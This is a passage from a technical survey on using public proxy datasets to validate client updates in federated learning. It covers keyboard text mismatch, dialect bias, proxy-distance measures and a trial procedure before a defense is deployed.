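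A model could also keep its accuracy while a gradient-based defense fails. In the example with faint images, the model correctly classifies the 80% of images that are clear under either labelling convention, but the server's and the hospital's updates point in largely opposite directions. To test a defense, researchers need to measure its scores for honest and malicious clients as well as the transferred model's accuracy.

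The histology experiment by Cao and colleagues took its root images from the clients' own data, so it did not test a proxy. The researchers also divided the tissue images among 40 simulated clients by class, not by hospital. The images were greyscale, which removes stain colour, one of the most visible differences between laboratories. FLTrust's low error under attack (12% to 14%, compared with 10% without an attack) therefore does not show how well it would work with data from another hospital.

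The closest medical test of outside data, in GAAvernor, used short treatment descriptions from Alaska rather than scans. Camelyon17 would suit a direct test, in which each client could hold one hospital's slides and the server could take its root data from another hospital.

### How typed messages differ from public text

Google's keyboard, Gboard, supported more than 600 language varieties by 2018, according to *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019). A server validating a federated keyboard model would need suitable text for each variety it checked.

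In *Mining, Analyzing, and Modeling Text Written on Mobile Devices*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2019) measured how text typed on phones and tablets differs from other writing. They searched web forums for posts with automatic signatures such as "Sent from my iPhone" and found about 760,000. These mobile posts averaged 30 words, compared with 48 for other posts on the same forums. Texting abbreviations appeared in 6.0% of mobile posts, compared with 4.8% of the others, and commas appeared in 19% of sentences in mobile posts, compared with 26% in the others.

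The device people wrote on made almost no difference to their choice of words. Vertanen and Kristensson compared word frequencies using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts use every word in the same proportions. Forum posts written on mobile devices scored 0.998 against other forum posts. The type of writing mattered far more, as the following comparison with four public sources shows.

| Text written on mobile devices | News | Wikipedia | Forum posts without a mobile signature | Twitter |
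|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Work emails | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Text messages | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

News and Wikipedia are poor matches for text messages, while Twitter is fairly close. Part of the difference is in everyday words such as "I", which was the most common word in the tweets but not among the 15 most common in news or Wikipedia. In addition, 8.5% of the words in text messages were missing from a 64,000-word vocabulary, compared with 2.6% of the words in mobile forum posts.

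These differences affect predictions. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. Models trained on news or Wikipedia had several times the perplexity of a model trained on a mixture of tweets, forums and blogs. In tests with recorded touchscreen typing, training only on news articles led to 75% more recognition errors than training on the mixture. Most of the improvement from extra data had come by 128 million words, so more text did not solve the problem.

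Cleaning public text can even make it a worse match. When Vertanen and Kristensson corrected likely typing errors in their training text, their models became slightly worse at predicting text messages, emails and forum posts. The models improved on sentences made up of familiar words but got worse on sentences with unfamiliar ones.

Small public collections of phone messages exist. Vertanen and Kristensson used about 23,000 messages from two of them, far more than the 100 examples that FLTrust typically uses. But each collection reflects the people who contributed to it. The larger one comes from the National University of Singapore, and a sample message in the study, "okay i am down liao", ends with a Singapore English word for "already". Such a collection might suit a keyboard model for Singapore but not one for Texas.

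Typed language also changes. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) lists new words such as "COVID-19" and "Wordle" among those missing from Gboard's vocabulary, along with deliberate misspellings such as "cooool". For Spanish, the missing words included verb forms specific to speakers in Spain, such as "cuidáis". Adding these and other words, then retraining, cut the share of unknown words by 7.3%. Public text collected before a word became popular can't show whether a client is using it sensibly.

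### Measured gaps on real phones

The best measurements come from Gboard. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, trained a small model on several kinds of public or artificial text and tested it on what people had typed. Each test ran on more than 100,000 phones, which sent back only the results. The raw public text was C4, a huge collection of web pages. A large language model picked out pages on topics people might discuss on their phones, wrote imaginary chats, and turned some of the pages into chats. The table gives the percentage of next words the small model predicted correctly for English-language users.

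| Training text | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 11.82 | 4.41 |
| C4 pages on suitable topics | 14.25 | 4.91 |
| Artificial chats | 13.08 | 4.01 |
| Suitable pages and artificial chats | 14.52 | 5.25 |
| The same mixture, filtered by a model trained on users' typing | 15.09 | 5.18 |

Federated training on users' own typing raised the US figure to 17%, which took about 1,100 rounds starting from the C4 model and 600 from the model trained on the mixture. Choosing the text well closed more than half of the gap between C4 and 17%, but even the best text fell short of 17%.

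Missing words explain little of the US gap, because C4 contained 99.6% of the model's vocabulary. Topic was not a reliable guide to style. A web page about barbecue classes, for example, may cover something people chat about without reading like a chat. The final US filter kept about half of the artificial chats but only 12% of the web pages the language model selected by topic.

For India, the artificial chats were a worse source than the raw web pages, and the final filter did not help. Wu and colleagues suggest that their artificial text was less similar to what users in India type. This result is the closest the study has to a measurement of the effect of dialect, but it does not isolate that effect. Users in India may also mix languages more often or type different names, and the models may suit them less well for other reasons.

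Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?*, found a similar gap on a different kind of text. A model trained on news-like pages from C4 correctly predicted 16.9% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) in posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Federated training raised this to 27–30%, depending on how strong the privacy protection was. The study used these posts in place of private data, so the result does not show how much C4 differs from typed messages.

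Live tests also indicate that public text is not enough. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that a federated model for Gboard beat one trained on a server. Xu and Zhang (2025) write in *Synthetic and federated* that training on users' data is still critical for launching Gboard's small models, even when the models are first trained on artificial chats.

All of these experiments trained a model on public text and tested it on private text. A defense does the reverse, since clients train the models on private text and the server tests them on public text. The drop in performance may differ between the two directions. For example, a model trained only on news may do badly on chat, while a model trained first on news and then on some chat may still do well on both.

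### Public text as validation data

Google first built validation data for a keyboard feature that corrects mistakes in whole sentences by finding ungrammatical sentences on public web pages and adding simulated typing errors. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' scores on this data did not correspond to how often users accepted their corrections in live tests. A server that ranked clients' models by their loss on such data could therefore rank them wrongly. The mismatch may come partly from the simulated errors rather than the public text.

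Zhang and colleagues improved the match by giving each validation sentence a weight between 0.01 and 2. The weight depended on two small language models, one trained on C4 and the other trained further on users' typing. Sentences to which the second model assigned a higher probability than the first tended to get more weight. The researchers then adjusted the weights to make the models' scores predict live results as well as possible.

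In a leave-one-out test on ten models with known live results, the weights reduced the mean squared prediction error by about a quarter, but the results varied widely, so this improvement is uncertain. A simpler rule that kept some sentences and dropped the rest gave a similar improvement on those models. On a second group of five models, the simpler rule's error was about 15 times as large as with no weighting.

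This method would be awkward to use in a defense because the server needs a model that has already learned from clients to correct its public text, and malicious clients could have influenced that model. The server also needs reliable live results for several earlier models. An established keyboard service may have both, but a new federation would not.

### When the model has already learned the public text

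Many keyboard models train on public text before federated learning begins. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) found that pretraining on C4 saved about 1,000 federated rounds. But using C4 again to check the clients would be a mistake, because the model has little left to learn from it.

Let P(w) be the loss on public text for a model with parameters w, and suppose initial training has brought P to a minimum. The gradient is then zero, and a small client update Δ changes the loss by about

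P(w + Δ) − P(w) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves. At a minimum this quantity can't be negative. Honest clients who teach the model how people type will therefore usually raise the loss on C4, while a client who sends an update of zero leaves it unchanged. Scoring by the fall in loss would rank the client who contributed nothing above the honest ones. FLTrust would have a reference update close to zero, with a direction that depended mostly on chance. Fresh pages from the same source would not help much, since the model has learned their style as well.

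Wang and colleagues tested how the timing of training on public text affects a model that learns from Stack Overflow posts through federated learning. The public text came from pages selected to resemble the posts. When the model trained on these pages halfway through 1,600 federated rounds, its final accuracy was 27.7% with strong privacy protection and 30.4% with weaker protection. When it trained on them after the last round, accuracy was 18.4% and 19.3%, both below the 20.5% reached with strong protection and no public text. The late training had undone much of what the model learned from the posts, although the pages were among the closest matches available.

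The problem that Mai and colleagues found with handwritten characters had a similar cause. Training on the server had overfitted the model to the server's own data.

### A client who writes in a dialect

An example with invented numbers shows how next-word loss on public text can score an honest client. In Scots, "see you the morn" means "see you tomorrow". Suppose only three words can follow "see you", with the percentages below. The third row is the shared model's prediction, and the fourth is the model's prediction after a Scots writer's phone has trained it on the writer's messages.

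| | tomorrow | later | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Scots writer's messages | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Shared model | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Scots writer's model | 20% | 30% | 50% |

On the public text, the Scots writer's model has an average loss of

−(0.60 log 0.20 + 0.38 log 0.30 + 0.02 log 0.50) ≈ 1.44

The next table compares it with three other models.

| Model | Loss on public text | Loss on the Scots writer's messages |
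|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Scots writer's model | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Useless model that gives each word one third | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Shared model with a backdoor in some other phrase | 0.81 | 1.86 |

The honest client's model has the highest loss on the public text, higher even than an untrained model's, while the backdoored model ties for the lowest. Yet training more than halved the loss on the messages of the honest client, a Scots writer.

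Comparing gradients gives the same result. For next-word prediction, training raises or lowers each word's score in proportion to the difference between the word's frequency in the text and the probability the model gives it. The server's public text moves the scores in the direction (0.10, −0.02, −0.08), while the Scots writer's messages move them in (−0.40, −0.20, 0.60). The cosine similarity between the two is −0.87, so FLTrust would give this client a trust score of zero.

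Even with matched data, the server would sometimes reject the client's update. Suppose the other users type "tomorrow" 55% of the time, "later" 40% and "the" 5%. A server with text from all users would accept the Scots writer's update only if more than about 8% of the typing came from people who write the same way. With the public text, the server would reject the update however many such people there were.

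A real update covers thousands of phrases, and a Scots writer shares most of them with other English speakers, so the overall cosine would be much less extreme and might well be positive. The client could still lose influence on the phrases that the model can't learn from other clients.

### Using a distant proxy

If no close proxy is available, the server can still use a distant one to detect severely damaged models. The news model that Vertanen and Kristensson trained had a perplexity of 374 on mobile forum posts. This is poor, but a model that gave each of its 64,000 words the same probability would have a perplexity of about 64,000. A server could set its limit between these values, which should let it accept most honest clients' models and still reject a model that a client has replaced with noise. Over a whole text, unlike on the single phrase above, a dialect writer's model should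 do far better than a useless one. For X-rays, the server could reject models that give every image the same diagnosis or do no better than guessing.

Such a lenient limit will miss careful attackers, so the server also needs other protection. Gboard's federated training already shortens any update above a fixed length and adds noise to the combined result, as Wu and colleagues describe. Both steps are meant to protect privacy, but shortening updates also limits how far one client can move the model and requires no validation data.

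Tests that need no matching labels are most useful in medicine, where inputs are easier to find than suitable labels. A server could measure the entropy of models' predictions on unlabelled public scans, use such scans for distillation, or use scans of unrelated conditions to look for backdoors. These methods avoid disputes over what counts as pneumonia, but a difference in scanners could still make an honest hospital's model look uncertain. Huang and colleagues' results with small photographs don't show how large this effect would be.

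Dropping the labels doesn't help with keyboard text, because labels weren't the problem. A model trained on a dialect may do as badly on standard text when judged by its uncertainty as when judged by its errors. A better option may be to test the merged model on the clients' own phones, as Wu and colleagues did. For each model, the standard deviation of their results between test runs was at most 0.05 percentage points, so an attack that lowered accuracy by a full point would stand out. Malicious phones could report false results, but if 1% of phones reported zero accuracy, an average of 14.5% would fall by only about 0.15 points. This test can reveal that an attack has lowered the model's accuracy, but not which clients were responsible.

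## Choosing a proxy and testing it before use

A server operator can't directly compare a public dataset with data that only the clients hold. Clients can help by sending summaries of their data or of how a model responds to it. Without their help, the operator can test the defense on other public data that stands in for the clients' data. Most published measures of fit are designed for choosing training data, and a dataset that is good for training may not be as good at exposing malicious clients.

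### Comparing the inputs

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a common measure called the proxy A-distance, in which "proxy" simply means "approximate". To compute it, mix public examples with examples from the clients, train a classifier to tell the two sources apart, and find its error rate e on examples it hasn't seen. The distance is

d = 2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that does no better than chance has an error rate of 50%, so d is 0. An error rate of 30% gives 0.8, and a classifier that makes no errors gives the maximum of 2. *Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis by Transferring Multi-source Knowledge* (2021) computed this distance with a classifier based only on which words a text contains, and used it to choose which collection of texts to learn from.

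In a federation, the clients would have to train the classifier. Each FedAUX client already trains one to tell its own data from the public data, and it could report the error rate. But that would only measure how closely the proxy matches one client's data. If a client had only cat photographs, its data would differ greatly from any balanced proxy, even one that matched the clients' combined data perfectly.

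The distance is also hard to interpret. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out that no obvious value separates similar datasets from dissimilar ones. A good classifier could probably tell USPS digits from MNIST by their sharpness and SVHN digits by their backgrounds, so both proxies would score close to 2. The distance would then be little help in choosing between them for FLTrust, and it also ignores labels.

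Hou (2023), in *Privately Customizing Prefinetuning to Better Match User Data in Federated Learning*, proposed a measure that compares a public dataset with all the clients together. A large language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The server computes the mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁ of the embeddings of the public text, and the clients supply noisy estimates of the same quantities, μ₂ and Σ₂, for their own text. The standard formula for the squared Fréchet distance between two normal distributions is

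‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

If each embedding were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give 4 + 1 = 5. Hou reports that the distance accurately predicted which public dataset was best for pretraining a model before federated learning, with little loss of privacy. Since the clients contribute only to averages, the server could probably collect those averages through secure aggregation.

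Summaries can be unsafe to share. *Private Wasserstein Distance* (2024) found that intermediate results of a federated method for computing another distance can leak raw data. Malicious clients could also send false summaries to make a bad proxy look good.

### Gradient subspace distance

Two datasets can look different and still have similar effects on a model. Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, therefore compare gradients instead of inputs. Their gradient subspace distance (GSD) works as follows:

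1. Take a batch of private images and a batch of public images, and give all of them random labels.
2. Using the same untrained or pretrained model for both batches, compute a separate gradient for each image.
3. For each batch, use singular value decomposition to find the k directions that capture most of the gradients. The experiments used k = 16.
4. Find the k principal angles θᵢ between the two sets of directions. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, and each later one comes from the closest pair at right angles to those already used.
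5. Combine the angles into one distance, d = √(Σ sin²θᵢ).

Suppose k is 1, the private direction is (1, 0) and the public direction is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle is 0.6, so d = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. If the public direction is instead (−1, 0), it lies on the same line as the private one, so d is 0. FLTrust would compute a cosine of −1 and reject every honest client. GSD can therefore give a perfect score to a proxy whose gradient points opposite to the private one.

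Gu and colleagues tested GSD on a training method that adds noise to gradients to protect privacy. The method uses public data to find the gradient directions that matter most, so it can add less noise. The table gives accuracy for house numbers and clothing, and AUC for X-rays. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher score than one without it, so random guessing gives 50%.

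| Private data | Public data | GSD | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | Other NIH X-rays | 0.15 | 69.02 |
| | Children's X-rays from Guangzhou | 0.36 | 66.62 |
| | None | – | 64.90 |
| | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.55 | 48.80 |
| SVHN house numbers | Other SVHN images | 0.25 | 91.32 |
| | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.31 | 89.29 |
| | MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.39 | 89.08 |
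| | None | – | 83.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Other clothing images | 0.34 | 85.25 |
| | Flower photographs | 0.43 | 84.54 |
| | MNIST digits | 0.50 | 83.91 |
| | None | – | 79.77 |

In each group, a smaller distance went with a higher score. GSD also correctly ranked general photographs as a better match than digits for house numbers, although accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. A competing measure, Task2Vec, rated CIFAR-100 and the Guangzhou X-rays as equally close to the NIH X-rays, yet CIFAR-100 reduced the X-ray model's accuracy to chance.

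GSD does not show whether using a public dataset is better than using none. MNIST, at a distance of 0.50, raised accuracy on clothing by four points, while CIFAR-100, at 0.55, ruined the X-ray model. An operator can use GSD to rank candidates but still needs to compare the chosen dataset with a run that uses no public data.

Gu and colleagues also report that a small network ranks datasets in the same order as larger networks do, but their results include an exception. For images of skin lesions, the small network placed CIFAR-100 closer than chest X-rays (a GSD of 0.67 against 0.76), while a larger vision model reversed the order (0.97 against 0.93). The scores followed the larger model's order, so it is safer to measure GSD on the model that the federation will train.

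Gu and colleagues tested gradient subspace distance (GSD) on 2,000 private X-rays and 300 private skin images, all held in one place and without privacy protection. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) points out that they proposed a private version but never tested it. The paper adds that GSD is zero for two datasets with the same images and different labels, because GSD replaces the labels with random ones. GSD therefore can't detect when a hospital and a public dataset define pneumonia differently.

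### Keeping the parts that fit

A server can also keep only the parts of a public dataset that resemble the clients' data. Wang and colleagues scored passages from C4 with a small language model trained privately on the clients' text and a large public one, and favoured passages to which both gave a high probability. A high probability from the small model suggests that a passage resembles the clients' text, and one from the large model suggests that it is well written and easy to learn. Training on 0.08% of C4 before federated learning worked about as well as training on all of it and took hours instead of more than a week.

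This selection method has two drawbacks for a defense. Malicious clients may have influenced the small model, as they could influence the weighted keyboard sentences described earlier. The method also favors passages that the small model already predicts well, so they may be poor for checking updates to that model, even if they are good for training a new one.

Chen and colleagues choose how to mix several public sources. They train a model fᵢ on each source and look for weights λᵢ that make the combined predictions as accurate as possible on private examples:

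minimise the average of L(Σ λᵢfᵢ(x), y), subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

where L is the loss. The method resembles SmartFL in reverse, as SmartFL weights clients' models by their loss on the server's data. Chen and colleagues add noise during the search to protect the private examples. Because the search uses real labels, it can distinguish sources that contain the same images with different labels.

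One test of the method used NIH X-rays as the private data and the labels for 14 conditions in CheXpert, another X-ray collection, as the public sources. The learned mixture reached an average AUC of 0.711, 0.037 higher than with equal weights. On emails from the company Enron, it lowered perplexity from 19.88 to 16.78. The search used 10% of the private X-ray training data and 30% of the email users. Nobody appears to have used such a mixture to check client updates, but an operator could try it where no single public source fits well.

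### Tuning training settings on a proxy

Engineers also use validation data to choose training settings such as the learning rate. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022), Kuo, Thaker and colleagues compared choosing these settings on clients with choosing them on a public proxy. They used two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and the handwritten characters of FEMNIST) and two text datasets (posts from Stack Overflow and Reddit). For each dataset, they trained models with 128 combinations of five settings and simulated searches that tried 16 combinations at a time.

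Evaluation on clients is noisy because a server can usually reach only a few of them at once and may add random noise for privacy. In these experiments, the typical size of the added noise was

M / (ε|S|)

where M is the number of evaluations, |S| the number of clients in each and ε the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means stricter privacy. CIFAR-10 had 100 validation clients, so a 1% sample was a single client. With 16 evaluations and ε = 1, the typical noise was 16, on an accuracy scale that runs only from 0 to 1. For Reddit, a 1% sample was about 99 clients, and the noise was still about 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

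With that much noise, the search was about as good as choosing settings at random. Tuning on the best available proxy was competitive with evaluating a 1% sample of clients without privacy noise. When ε was 1, even poorly matched proxy data was better than noisy client data. For example, Stack Overflow posts were a useful proxy for choosing the settings of a handwriting model.

Good settings transferred well between the two image datasets and between the two text datasets, but some mismatched pairs led to worse settings than random choice. Noise tends to average out when more clients take part, but adding clients doesn't correct a proxy that ranks the wrong settings highest. A proxy is therefore most useful when the operator can't reach enough clients.

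These results are encouraging for using proxies as evaluation data, but choosing settings is easier than checking clients' updates. The search covered server learning rates from one millionth to one tenth, and a very bad learning rate ruins training on almost any dataset. The difference between a malicious update and an honest one may be much smaller. The proxy models were also trained on the proxy itself, whereas a defense uses the proxy to test models that clients trained on other data.

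### Are the benchmark pairs too close?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, criticise research on private learning for testing pairs of "public" and "private" datasets that are unrealistically alike. A common experiment is to train a model on ImageNet and then adapt it, with privacy protection, to CIFAR-10. They point out that every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet, so the model has already been trained on images of cats and aeroplanes. Removing duplicate images would not solve this, because both datasets sample the same kind of web photograph.

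Public data might represent sensitive tasks well, a scenario called "Transfermania", or it might not, a scenario called "Privacyland". In Privacyland, success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a method will work on hospital data. Some benchmarks treated as private are also partly public. *SynBench* (2025) found about half the training examples of one of them, HoC, in a public web corpus.

The criticism applies to much of the evidence on proxies for federated servers. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share nine of their ten classes, and both contain ordinary web photographs. CIFAR-100 shares no classes with CIFAR-10, but the two come from the same larger collection. Measured by GSD, CIFAR-100 was even closer to CIFAR-10 (0.20) than other CIFAR-10 images were (0.24). A defense that works with such similar datasets may fail when the clients' data come from unusual scanners.

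One part of the objection is weak, however, for the STL-10 experiment by Mai and colleagues. Their model reached only about 22% accuracy when trained on the server's data alone, so it had not already learned the task from the proxy. It is still doubtful whether honest clients' updates would agree as well with the server's if the clients' and server's photographs were less alike. The objection is also weaker for the backdoor tests that used handwritten characters, random noise or, for traffic signs, unrelated photographs.

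In one of several replies, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) adapted pretrained models with differential privacy and came within a few percent of the best non-private accuracy on four datasets, two of them medical. In a later version of their own paper, Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence for Transfermania, but note that the study did not train a private model from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the public data helped.

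*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) compares private models trained from scratch with private models built on publicly trained features. On three datasets that differed substantially from the public data, the models trained from scratch were unusable, while those built on public features came close to non-private performance. The paper's theory assumes that the public and private tasks depend on the same small set of features, and it uses a linear model, which is much simpler than a neural network.

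*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2026) found that the benefit of public data varies even within medicine. At ε = 3, pretraining on ImageNet raised the AUC for detecting diabetic eye disease from about 66% to 79%. On chest X-rays at the same privacy level, a method without public data did best. To make techniques easier to compare, the paper proposes tracking results separately in four settings, ranging from no public data to public data of any kind.

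All these replies concern training. They make it plausible that ordinary photographs can help with a medical task, but they don't show that a server could use such photographs to recognise an honest hospital.

### A trial before deployment

None of these works gives a procedure for testing a proxy before a defense relies on it. The procedure below is inferred from their methods and results, and it replaces the real clients' data with a second public dataset divided among simulated clients.

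1. **Train on the proxy alone.** Test the resulting model on the simulated clients' data. If it does nearly as well as a federated model, the two datasets are probably too close for a realistic trial. If it does no better than guessing, check that the labels mean the same thing in both. A weak model is not a reason to discard the proxy, since FLTrust worked with root data that was too limited to train a good one.
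2. **Count rejected honest clients.** Run the defense without attackers and record which clients it rejects or gives almost no weight. Divide the data along natural lines, such as by hospital or region, because a low average can hide one hospital that the server rejects every time. Repeat the count late in training, when disputed labels may matter more. Even if the server rejects none of 50 independent clients, its true rejection rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.
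3. **Widen the gap on purpose.** Start with matched data, then change the class mix, the source of the inputs and the labelling rules one at a time. Include attackers who have downloaded the proxy, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Record a measure of fit at each step. If real clients can supply the same measure, the operator can estimate how close the real proxy is to the point where the defense fails.
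4. **Compare with a defense that uses no data.** Run the same attacks against the geometric median or bucketing. With 30% malicious clients, Mai and colleagues' filters did worse than the geometric median alone. A proxy that adds nothing in this comparison may still be useful against a malicious majority, which the operator should test separately.

The trial is only as realistic as its simulated clients. An operator who plans to use NIH X-rays as a proxy could give the simulated hospitals CheXpert images, but should also try images that differ more from the proxy, such as the children's X-rays from Guangzhou. Otherwise the operator could repeat the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues criticise.

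The operator should also check a dataset's licence and history. For example, TinyImages, the source of CIFAR-10's images, was withdrawn by its creators after researchers found offensive images in it. Someone may have tampered with a public dataset before or after its release, so the operator should inspect a sample and keep a fixed copy whose checksum matches the publisher's.
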